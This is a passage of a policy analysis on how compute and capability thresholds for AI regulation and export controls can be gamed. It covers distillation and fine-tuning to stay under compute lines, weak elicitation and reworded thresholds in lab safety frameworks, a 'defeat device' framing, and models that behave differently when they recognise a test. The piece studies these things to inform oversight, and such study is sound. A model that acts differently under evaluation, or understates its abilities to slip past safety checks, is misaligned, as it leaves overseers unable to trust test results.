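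A chip very close to these limits already existed. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the performance of AMD's MI325X at 20,800, within 1 percent of the limit, and that of the H200 at 15,832. AMD had launched the MI325X in 2024, before the rule, and BIS set the limits to include it, naming it in the rule as an example of what it meant to allow. Someone who saw the MI325X on a chart of chip performance without dates could easily mistake it for a chip designed to fit under a limit, like the H20.

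Several conditions in the rule make it harder to design chips to sit just under its limits. The rule covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company gains nothing by designing a new chip at 20,999. An applicant must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch. An independent American laboratory must choose and test samples from each shipment, whereas carmakers and companies with leases mostly ran their own tests. Sales of a product to China cannot exceed half of its sales to American users. A chip that meets the numerical limits gets only a case-by-case review, so an exporter can satisfy every condition and still be refused.

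It is hard to tell from sales how well this works, because China has imposed its own limits. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, then stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, did not explain why. Washington had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had withheld permission for large imports, and about 600,000 H200s were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong.

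### Counting the data centre

CSET noted in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips from cloud providers outside China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted on this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries.

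The new threshold applies to the total performance that a data centre provides to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Anyone who knowingly exports advanced chips to the data centre needs a licence if that total exceeds 12,000,000. Each H200 counts for 15,832, so 757 is the most that can stay under the threshold.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that BIS adds up "linked" data centres, meaning sites on a network that share work as a unified whole. Operators therefore can't stay under the limit simply by splitting one large service between several buildings. The law firm advises operators with several sites to check whether BIS would count them together, and to consider separating the computing they provide to Chinese customers from the rest. This is ordinary compliance advice,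 and separation could make the rule easier to enforce, but it could also be the first step in designing services of 700 chips each. The rule is only weeks old, BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, and there is no evidence yet of how operators will respond.

### The lines at 10^25 and 10^26

For most language models, a good approximation of the number of operations used in training is

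training operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the word fragments it learns from. Each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software corrects the model. Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count toward the total.

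Reaching 10^25 operations is no longer very expensive. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed would need about 7 million hours, which would cost $14 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Both the speed and the price are assumptions, and the estimate excludes staff, data and failed experiments.

| Measure | Threshold | What it triggers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Above 10^25 | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
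| US Executive Order 14110 | Above 10^26 | Reports to the government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Rule | 10^26 | Export licences for the parameters of unpublished models | Rescinded in November 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Above 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Above 10^26 | Similar duties | Due to apply from January 2027 |

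No federal measure in the table is still in force. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally removed most of it, including the entry for model parameters.

Crossing the EU threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training triggers duties rather than a tax. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that a model will cross it. The provider must then test the model for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. But it can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. These duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later.

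### How a capable model can stay below

*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines techniques that save training operations while preserving or improving a model's abilities. The most familiar is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed such enhancements and found that most improved results on particular tests more than a fivefold increase in training operations would. Fine-tuning typically used under 1 percent of the computation of the original training. On those tests, a model trained with 2 × 10^24 operations and then enhanced could match an unenhanced one trained with 10^25.

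DeepSeek said that turning its V3 model into the reasoning model R1 cost $294,000, about 5 percent of the $5.6 million it had reported for training V3. This improved the model's mathematics and programming far more than 5 percent more of the original training would have.

A developer can also start from someone else's model. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations, and another trains it further with 4 × 10^24. Neither company has used 10^25 operations, but training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^25 in total.

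Distillation trains a small model to imitate a large one. Meta used it for Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, which learned partly from a larger model called Behemoth. Meta released only the smaller models. By the formula above, training Maverick took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, less than a quarter of the EU threshold, while training Behemoth took about 5.2 × 10^25, about five times the threshold. A count of Maverick's own training therefore leaves out the computation used to train Behemoth, which gave Maverick some of its ability.

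Developers can also have a model do more of its computing after training, when people use it. The model can write out long chains of reasoning, or try a problem a hundred times and pick the best answer. None of the thresholds in the table counts this computing, and the model's provider may not control how much of it a customer does.

All of these techniques have ordinary commercial uses. A small distilled model is cheaper to run, and Meta would have had reason to make Maverick even without the EU threshold. A model that stays under a threshold this way is therefore weak evidence of avoidance, unlike the H20, which Nvidia had no reason to make apart from the export rule.

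### What the rules count

The EU has closed some of these gaps. Its threshold applies to cumulative computation, and a recital in the AI Act lists pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training data written by a model) as examples of what counts. A company that stops pre-training at 9.9 × 10^24 operations therefore cannot exclude further training by calling it fine-tuning. California also counts fine-tuning and other later training by the developer.

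Counting the computing used to generate synthetic data captures little of what a model gains from distillation. A large model needs about two operations per active parameter for each token it generates. If a model with 300 billion active parameters generates a trillion tokens to train a smaller one, that takes 6 × 10^23 operations, or 6 percent of the EU threshold. A regulator would have to count some of the larger model's own training to reflect where the smaller model's ability came from. New York's legislature took another approach in a bill it passed in June 2025, which covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million.

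Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold is 10^25. The rule spares thousands of businesses that make small adjustments, but it is a poor guide to danger, since R1 needed only about a twentieth of the computation that went into its original model. It also creates another notch. A company that used 32 percent would avoid duties that apply at 34 percent, although a regulator would struggle to verify the difference.

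The guidelines also accept estimates of training computation that are accurate to within 30 percent. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith may therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the 10^25 threshold.

The most useful safeguard is the Commission's power to designate a model that falls below 10^25. It can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and can consider the model's size, test results and number of users. A developer that trims its training compute to 9.5 × 10^24 avoids the presumption but may still face the duties. As with the principles in accounting, this power deters developers only if they expect the Commission to use it.

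None of this deals directly with computation spent after training. If capability were the main trigger, as Koessler and colleagues recommend, evaluators could at least give the model plenty of computing time to work through its answers.

### Do developers cluster below the lines?

The research group Epoch AI publishes the best public data on training computation. By June 2025 it had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 floating-point operations. A bunching study would need to identify the models slightly below that level, at 8 or 9 × 10^24, and Epoch's estimates are not precise enough to do this.

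Many developers no longer publish the size of their models or the amount of training data, so Epoch has to infer the computation from hardware, costs or test results. It grades its confidence in each estimate. The best grade means the true value is probably within a factor of three of the estimate, and the lower grades allow a factor of 10 or 30. If nine in ten estimates with the best grade fall within the factor of three, and errors are equally likely in either direction on a logarithmic scale, a model trained with 9 × 10^24 operations would have about a 44 percent chance of appearing above 10^25. Estimates for a real cluster of models just below 10^25 would spread from about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^25, so nobody could recognise the cluster from them.

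American fuel economy ratings were precise enough to avoid this problem. But even exact figures for AI models would leave a small sample. If a hypothetical 60 models were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 3 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^25, only about six would fall within 20 percent below the threshold.

Some developers do publish enough for the formula to give a fairly exact answer. The table lists seven models from 2024 and 2025.

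| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Operations | Multiple of the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 17 billion | 22 trillion | 2.2 × 10^24 | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 17 billion | 40 trillion | 4.1 × 10^24 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.7 billion | 18 trillion | 7.9 × 10^24 | 0.8 |
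| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 3.8 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 288 billion | about 30 trillion | 5.2 × 10^25 | 5.2 |

None of the seven models appears to have been designed to fit just under a limit, as Nvidia's H20 chip was. The closest model below the threshold, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, is about 20 percent under it, and Alibaba had released a model of nearly the same size in November 2023, before EU negotiators settled on the threshold. But many other models have no public compute figures, and they could still be clustered just below the threshold.

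The notch model suggests that if developers respond to the EU threshold of 10^25 operations, smaller companies planning to train just above it should respond first. A company that plans to use 1.2 × 10^25 operations could get under the threshold by cutting its training by a fifth. That usually reduces a model's performance only slightly, and it saves money on training as well as the cost of the EU duties. Companies at the frontier train far beyond the threshold and would have to give up most of their models' abilities to get back under it.

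There is even less evidence at the 10^26 threshold. Epoch estimated that OpenAI used less computation to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than it had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier. A legal threshold is unlikely to explain the drop, because the executive order was no longer in force and California had not yet passed its law. Epoch attributed it to OpenAI getting better returns from further training of a smaller model. A bunching study would have to allow for the fact that developers sometimes reduce computation for purely technical reasons.

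So it is unknown whether developers cluster below either line. The Commission is better placed than outsiders to find out, because providers of general-purpose models must record their training computation and give the figure to its AI Office on request, although many open-source models below the systemic-risk line are exempt. The office could use those figures to test whether models bunch just below 10^25 and, if they do, whether the bunching appeared only after the duties began.

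### The argument over the EU figure

EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 threshold in December 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Three years later the threshold is the same, and people disagree about whether it is now too low, too high or still about right.

The first argument for raising the threshold is the number of models it covers. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Many of these will be well behind the best models, and reviewing them will take a small regulator's time and their makers' money. The Act's definition also supports raising the threshold, because it ties systemic risk to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and a fixed number describes those models less well as they improve.

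The opposing argument is that a given amount of computation produces more ability every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, performance that once required 10^25 operations would require about 4.4 × 10^23 three years later. The estimate is uncertain and comes from models trained up to 2023, but if it is even roughly right, a model with the same abilities as one that would have crossed the threshold in 2023 could now fall far below it. If the concern is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, improvements in other models do not reduce that risk.

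One side measures a model's distance from the frontier and the other its absolute level of danger, and no single number of operations can track both. Absolute danger seems the better basis for duties about weapons and cyberattacks, since the harm depends on what a model can do. But the Commission need not cut the threshold to 4 × 10^23 operations, which would cover a great many harmless models. It could instead keep 10^25 as a filter and designate dangerous models below it, provided that the AI Office has the staff to find them.

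The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without a new law, unless the European Parliament or member states object. Raising it would remove the incentive to stay below 10^25 for most of the smaller companies that now have one, but it would create the same incentive for developers training models close to the new threshold.

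## Company reports: do AI capability thresholds invite the same behaviour?

A developer can calculate how many operations it used to train a model, but it has to judge whether the model could help someone build a weapon. Capability thresholds tie safeguards to such judgements. Anthropic, for example, uses the label CB-1 for models that could help produce known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for those that could help create new ones. Developers publish most of these judgements in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Readers usually have to trust the developer's account of how it ran the tests.

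### What a developer gains by staying below

Crossing a threshold obliges a developer to add safeguards, which cost money and annoy customers. Anthropic sells its strongest model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, but organisations must apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. When Anthropic launched the earlier Fable 5, it said that the safeguards sent some queries, including some harmless ones, to a weaker model in under 5 percent of sessions. Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 percent to reduce false alarms, but still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology.

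Delaying a release can cost far more than losing customers. Suppose a model would earn $100 million a month, and its safeguards would take two months to build and then deter 2 percent of customers (all invented figures). Crossing the threshold costs $200 million in delayed sales and $2 million a month after that. A developer that has already built the safeguards loses only the $2 million a month. The incentive to stay below a threshold is therefore strongest the first time a developer approaches it.

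A developer also controls much more of the process than a carmaker does. It decides how to word the threshold, which tests to run, how hard to push the model to show its abilities (elicitation), and what the results mean.

| Developer's choice | How it could keep a model below | Carmaker's nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Wording the threshold | Define the danger narrowly | None, because legislators set the limit |
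| Choosing the tests | Leave out the skills that matter most | None, because regulators prescribe the test |
| Elicitation | Allow one attempt and few tools | Preparing the car for the test |
| Reading the result | Treat a high score as inconclusive | None, because an inspector compares two numbers |

Most capability thresholds are descriptions, so developers have no number like 14.5 miles per gallon to aim for. A developer can't plan for a model to fall 1 percent inside such a threshold, and researchers can't look for models bunched there. But a developer that writes its own threshold can change the threshold instead of the model.

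A developer that makes its model look weak also gives up its main selling point, whereas a carmaker loses no customers by recording low emissions in a laboratory. Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 by announcing that they had solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The need to attract customers limits how far a developer can play down general scientific ability, but it does less to stop a developer playing down abilities that few customers pay for. A developer can also advertise its best result on one test and report an ordinary attempt on another.

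### Rewriting the thresholds

Developers have repeatedly revised their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause that lets it relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to relax safeguards only if doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its standard for protecting models against theft, shortly before it first had to meet that standard. The new version no longer required protection against many insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that run the models. Anthropic published the change, and the standard concerned safeguards, not the capabilities that trigger them. Even so, the timing could raise suspicion, as it would if a carmaker could relax its own emissions rules in the month of the test.

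Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it adopted version 3 of its framework. According to *Section 2*, a summary of the first evaluations under the new version, Anthropic now puts less weight on whether a model is above or below a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk. The company explained that models had come close to its thresholds without any test that could settle whether they had crossed them, and that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards alone. It also dropped its commitment to hold a model back unilaterally if the required safeguards were not ready, arguing that this would achieve little while competitors carried on.

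In accounting terms, Anthropic moved from a bright-line rule towards a principle. The experiments with finance chiefs suggest that a principle restrains people mainly when they expect to defend their judgement to someone who can punish them. The company's explanation is plausible because its tests had become inconclusive, but the change also gave it more discretion just as its models were approaching the thresholds.

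Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists further updates to two thresholds, for automating AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz found the new wording of the research threshold harder to understand but acceptable. He objected that the weapons threshold now covers only a model's ability to substitute for scarce human experts, and leaves out other ways it might help. A month later, Anthropic cited a new model's limited ability to substitute for such experts as a reason for placing it below CB-2.

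The narrower wording may be an honest attempt to identify what matters most, and a specific criterion is easier to check than a vague one. Some revisions also add duties. In September 2025, for example, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale. Mowshowitz expects developers to modify a threshold once a model has crossed it without harm, but also to act on an obvious danger even if the model is below the threshold.

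### Which tests, and what readers learn about them

The best evidence on how developers report their tests comes from Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* They compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a checklist of what outsiders need to know about tests of models' chemical and biological abilities.

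OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one of its tests and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind at most 5 of 19. Seven of the criteria went unmet for every test at all three companies. None of the companies gave sample questions, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed its conclusions.

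A test's format can affect whether it shows that a model has improved. In OpenAI's tests, o3 scored 59 percent on virology questions that asked for a single correct answer, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which wrote the questions, later used a harder format in which a model had to pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent while o1 scored 35. The easier format had hidden a real improvement, perhaps because both models had reached the highest score it could usefully measure. SecureBio published its recommended format only after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI had not departed from a known standard.

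Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with its own earlier models but not with people. Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three, although the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. The original chart showed steady progress, but not that the model had reached expert level.

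Omissions like these leave outsiders unable to tell whether an evaluation was careful or merely convenient for the company, but they do not show that a company manipulated anything. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may withhold details to avoid helping attackers or competitors, and recommend that an independent party check the details in private. They chose three of the most detailed reports available, and their impression is that reporting has improved over time.

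### How hard the developer tried

Evaluators can get very different scores from the same model. In early 2025 Anthropic ran part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which a score of 1 roughly matches a human expert. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.24 and the older Claude 3.6 Sonnet scored 0.21. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had already got 0.51 from the older model on the same tasks. The gap between METR's and Anthropic's scores for the older model was ten times the gap Anthropic found between the two models.

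Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's because the two used different infrastructure. If most of the gap came from METR's better elicitation, Anthropic's result was weak evidence of what the model could do. These models are long out of date, and the example doesn't show how well Anthropic tests its models today, but it does show that a developer's own score can be far below an outsider's.

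The number of attempts has a similar effect. A model that solves a task 10 percent of the time has a 65 percent chance of solving it at least once in ten tries:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65

A score from one attempt can understate the danger, because a user who can recognise a good answer gets much of the benefit of making ten attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research ability, then recalculated it with several attempts and got about 0.72. The correction made its model look more dangerous, and a developer determined to stay below a threshold would have avoided making it.

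In a more extreme case from 2024, Meta concluded from low scores on its own cybersecurity tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence at the time. Researchers at Google then let a model reason step by step and use ordinary software tools, and its score on one test rose from 5 to 100 percent. Meta had no strict threshold to stay below, so the low scores were probably just the result of weak testing. But if a test that triggered safeguards understated a model's abilities in the same way, outsiders could not tell whether the company had tested poorly or kept the score low on purpose.

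### Conclusions that the evidence did not support

In mid-2025 critics argued that the leading developers' published results did not justify the developers' conclusions about safety. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners real help in making known biological weapons, which would have put them over its threshold. Its o3 model matched or beat human experts on most of the tests OpenAI reported. OpenAI did not explain why these results left the model just short of the threshold, or what score would have put it over.

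The critics found a similar problem at Anthropic. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company stopped treating one set of biology tests as valid evidence that a model was safe, because models were scoring too close to the maximum. In its next major report, it stated that its new models were below the threshold on those tests, without repeating the warning.

This criticism was about reasoning, and the conclusions may still have been right. METR (2026) made the distinction explicit in May 2026, when it reviewed an Anthropic report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that catastrophic risk was very low if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic originally presented. It accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field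 since its release. METR also objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, because METR's research had found that people struggle to give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

### Safeguards applied in doubt

From 2025 several developers acted against the incentive. In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would give significant help to someone seeking biological or similar weapons. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released the model under ASL-3, its name for a stricter set of safeguards. Anthropic had not shown that the model was dangerous, and could have used that uncertainty to avoid the expense of the stricter safeguards.

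Within months OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI also said that their strongest models might have dangerous abilities in biology, and that they had added safeguards. That November Anthropic kept Claude Opus 4.5 at ASL-3, which Mowshowitz called "a non-trivial decision" in *Claude Opus 4.5*. Anthropic expected to treat later models as if they had reached the next level for autonomy. In August 2026 OpenAI also said it could not rule out that its Astra model had reached the higher of its two cyberattack levels.

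These decisions are strong evidence that developers do not routinely arrange results to stay below their thresholds, but they do not prove good faith. Once a company has built the safeguards, applying them to one more model costs little. A company that announces a dangerous level of ability also tells customers how powerful its product is.

A developer can also declare that a model needs safeguards and then apply them incompletely. Anthropic's protections against biological misuse include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the company left them off for contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August 2026 risk report.

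### Anthropic's judgements in late 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, which it treats as CB-1 but not CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), this is because Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1 and still had several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model. These weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable 5. It also temporarily widened the margin of safety in the model's cybersecurity safeguards, which therefore block more harmless requests.

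A comparison with the previous model depends on the judgement about that model being right. Anthropic had placed Mythos 5.1 below CB-2 three weeks earlier with some uncertainty, according to its *System Card* (2026) for that release. Small gains in capability can also add up. If each release were 20 percent more capable than the last (an invented figure), the fourth would be about twice as capable as the starting point, though no single comparison would look alarming.

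Mythos 5.2 followed in November, and Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results of an exercise in which teams of experts used the model to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Thirteen of 16 participants in one group and 14 of 16 in the other said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed.

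On the other side, no team's report had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new an idea was. Mowshowitz agreed that the model was probably below CB-2, but doubted that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance and asked what higher number would have put the model above the threshold. Reed and colleagues had found the same gap in all three reports from 2025. The estimated time saved rose by almost four-fifths from one model to the next, but readers still can't tell how much further it would have to rise to cross CB-2.

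Anthropic's threshold for AI research does contain a number. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a summary of the framework as of early 2026, gives it as compressing two years of progress into one, or doubling the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares what Anthropic told the public in August with the private version of its report, which METR was able to read.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
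|---|---|
| Anthropic, public report | "not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic, private report | Just under 2, but plausibly more |
| METR, from one of Anthropic's indicators | 1.97 |
| METR, October 2026, depending on method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |

A figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 is about as close as Nvidia's H20, which came within 1.3 percent of an export limit. Nvidia knew the H20's performance exactly and chose it, whereas nobody can measure the pace of research to within 1.5 percent, and it is hard to see how a company could steer it to 1.97. Anthropic did choose how to describe this uncertain figure. It thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which supports what it told the public, but it left out that a figure above 2 was plausible.

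METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. The public can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic said it was removing information that could speed up other developers.

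The wording of the threshold could decide whether a company reaches it. In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show a "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI caused 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.8, which is below the threshold. Without the word "attributable", the same facts would put the company at the threshold. Counting only AI's contribution is reasonable, since the threshold is about AI automating research, but outsiders would need Anthropic's private data to check the split.

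Mowshowitz disputed Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered this threshold. METR (2026), working from tests and some information from Anthropic in September, found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. But METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Full automation and a doubled pace are different conditions, so METR's finding does not settle the dispute.

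### How far the Volkswagen comparison holds

Ferrara's *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) defines a system as having a defeat device if it detects an evaluation, secretly changes its behaviour in response, and as a result does better on the evaluation's stated criterion than it does in ordinary use. Volkswagen's diesels, which ran their emission controls fully only during the test, meet all three conditions. Ferrara also distinguishes a test's stated criterion from its purpose. A model that hides an ability can meet the stated condition for release while defeating the test's purpose, which is to find out what the model can do.

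Ferrara's main example of a developer's deliberate conduct is Meta's Llama 4. In April 2025 Meta submitted "Llama-4 Maverick Experimental" to LMArena, a public leaderboard, where it briefly ranked second. Meta released a different version of Maverick to the public. LMArena said Meta's interpretation of its policy had not matched what it expected from developers. It published more than 2,000 of its model comparisons and tightened its rules.

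The case is closer to a carmaker sending a specially prepared car to the laboratory than to Volkswagen's software, because the released model did not have to detect when it was being tested. Meta also concealed this only partly, since the tested version had "Experimental" in its name. More importantly, a leaderboard rewards high scores, while a developer trying to avoid safeguards wants low ones. Meta's conduct is therefore evidence that a developer will prepare a special version for a commercially important test, but not that developers hide dangerous abilities.

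Developers sometimes test for dangerous abilities on a version of a model that is more likely to show them than the one on sale. To measure how well Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant with reduced safety training, which was less likely to refuse. Volkswagen, by contrast, programmed its diesel cars to emit less pollution in tests than on the road.

The comparison also depends on someone being able to measure the harm outside the official test, as engineers did with diesel cars on the road. The nearest equivalent in AI is an outside group getting better performance from a model than its developer did, as METR did on RE-Bench. Like the first road tests, that result showed a gap but not its cause. Anthropic's low score also didn't break a legal limit like those on car emissions, because the company had set the threshold itself, although some laws now attach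 duties to such frameworks.

The analogy needs most care on intent. Researchers have found that some models behave differently when they recognise a test, even though nobody designed them to. Ferrara's definition covers this because it depends only on behaviour, much as American car rules define a defeat device by its effect. But the General Motors engineers who enriched the fuel mixture in Cadillacs knew what they had done, whereas a developer whose model picked up such behaviour in training may be as misled by the test results as the public is. Ferrara accepts that holding developers liable for it would require extending the law. It would be fairer to blame a developer that found the behaviour and still relied on the results.

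Ferrara collected 30 published cases and classed 11 of them as engineered. Those 11 include inflated benchmark scores, political censorship, and models that researchers altered for experiments. In none of them did a developer hide a dangerous ability in order to stay below a safety threshold. The 30 cases also include models that treat people differently according to their dialect, a serious fault that doesn't involve recognising a test. The Volkswagen comparison is therefore useful as a warning about relying on tests that the tested party controls, but much less useful as a description of what developers have been caught doing.

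### What would count as proof

A low score proves very little by itself. Poor elicitation can only make a model look weaker than it is, so carelessness, lack of time and deliberate gaming all lower the score. Evidence of gaming would have to distinguish it from the other two causes.

Internal documents could show intent, as the emails about Repo 105 did at Lehman Brothers. A message asking evaluators to stop at one attempt because ten would cross the threshold would be proof, and so would records of a higher score that the company knew about and left out of its report. A revised threshold would be strong evidence if the company had already seen a result above the old one and had no other reason for the change. No evidence of this kind has become public for any capability threshold.

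The closest documented case is the difference between Anthropic's public and private statements about the pace of its research. This does not prove the same behaviour, because the company's central estimate was below 2 and it gave the private version to an evaluator who was free to publish the conclusion. But it does show that the company gave the public a more definite answer about a threshold than its own analysis supported.

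Outsiders could also look for a pattern across many models. If a developer gave its models many attempts and the best tools on the tests it advertises, but one attempt and few tools on the tests that trigger safeguards, the developer's lack of skill would not explain the difference. Researchers would need to match the two kinds of test for difficulty and cost, and to know how the developer ran each one. All three companies left these elicitation details incomplete in the reports Reed and colleagues examined.

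## Outside checks on AI developers' threshold claims

The engineers who exposed Volkswagen could rent a Jetta and measure its exhaust without asking the company. Outsiders can also pay to use most released AI models, but safeguards block many dangerous requests, so it is hard to find out what the models could do without the safeguards. Developers also don't release every model. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers a "Model 2" that is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and that the company kept for internal use. An outsider therefore usually needs the developer's cooperation, or a law that compels it, to check a claim about a capability threshold.

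| Arrangement | Who chooses the test | Who sees the model | Who may publish | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Developer and outside evaluators | Both, and the EU's AI Office on demand | Developer, in summary | Developer must add safeguards or hold the model back; the Commission can step in |
| California and New York laws | Developer | Developer, and anyone it invites | Developer | No automatic consequence |
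| US access before release | Not public | Federal government | Not public | Officially voluntary |
| METR at Anthropic | METR | METR, within limits | METR, after redactions | Anthropic decides |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Each assessor, within an agreed scope | Each assessor, within that scope | Each assessor, after redactions and possible delay | OpenAI decides |

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers to evaluate models that pose systemic risk, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 describes one way to do it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, so it has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

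Developers that sign agree to use elicitation methods that at least match the state of the art. They can give the model more computing time, better tools or further training, and they must put in as much effort as the people likely to misuse it. Meta's weak cybersecurity tests of 2024 would probably not have met this standard.

Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least about as safe as one the developer has already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody suitable. A public call open for 20 business days can count as a search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

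That decision must include a safety margin for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that users get around. The Code doesn't set the size of the margin, so even a careless developer can claim to have one.

Before release, the developer sends the AI Office a report with its reasons for accepting the risk, any outside evaluations, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so the office should see some of what Reed and colleagues found missing from public reports. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself, restrict or recall it, and fine the developer up to 3 percent of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

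### State laws and federal access

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. Before releasing a frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state to what extent outside evaluators took part, though it may lawfully report that none did. A developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

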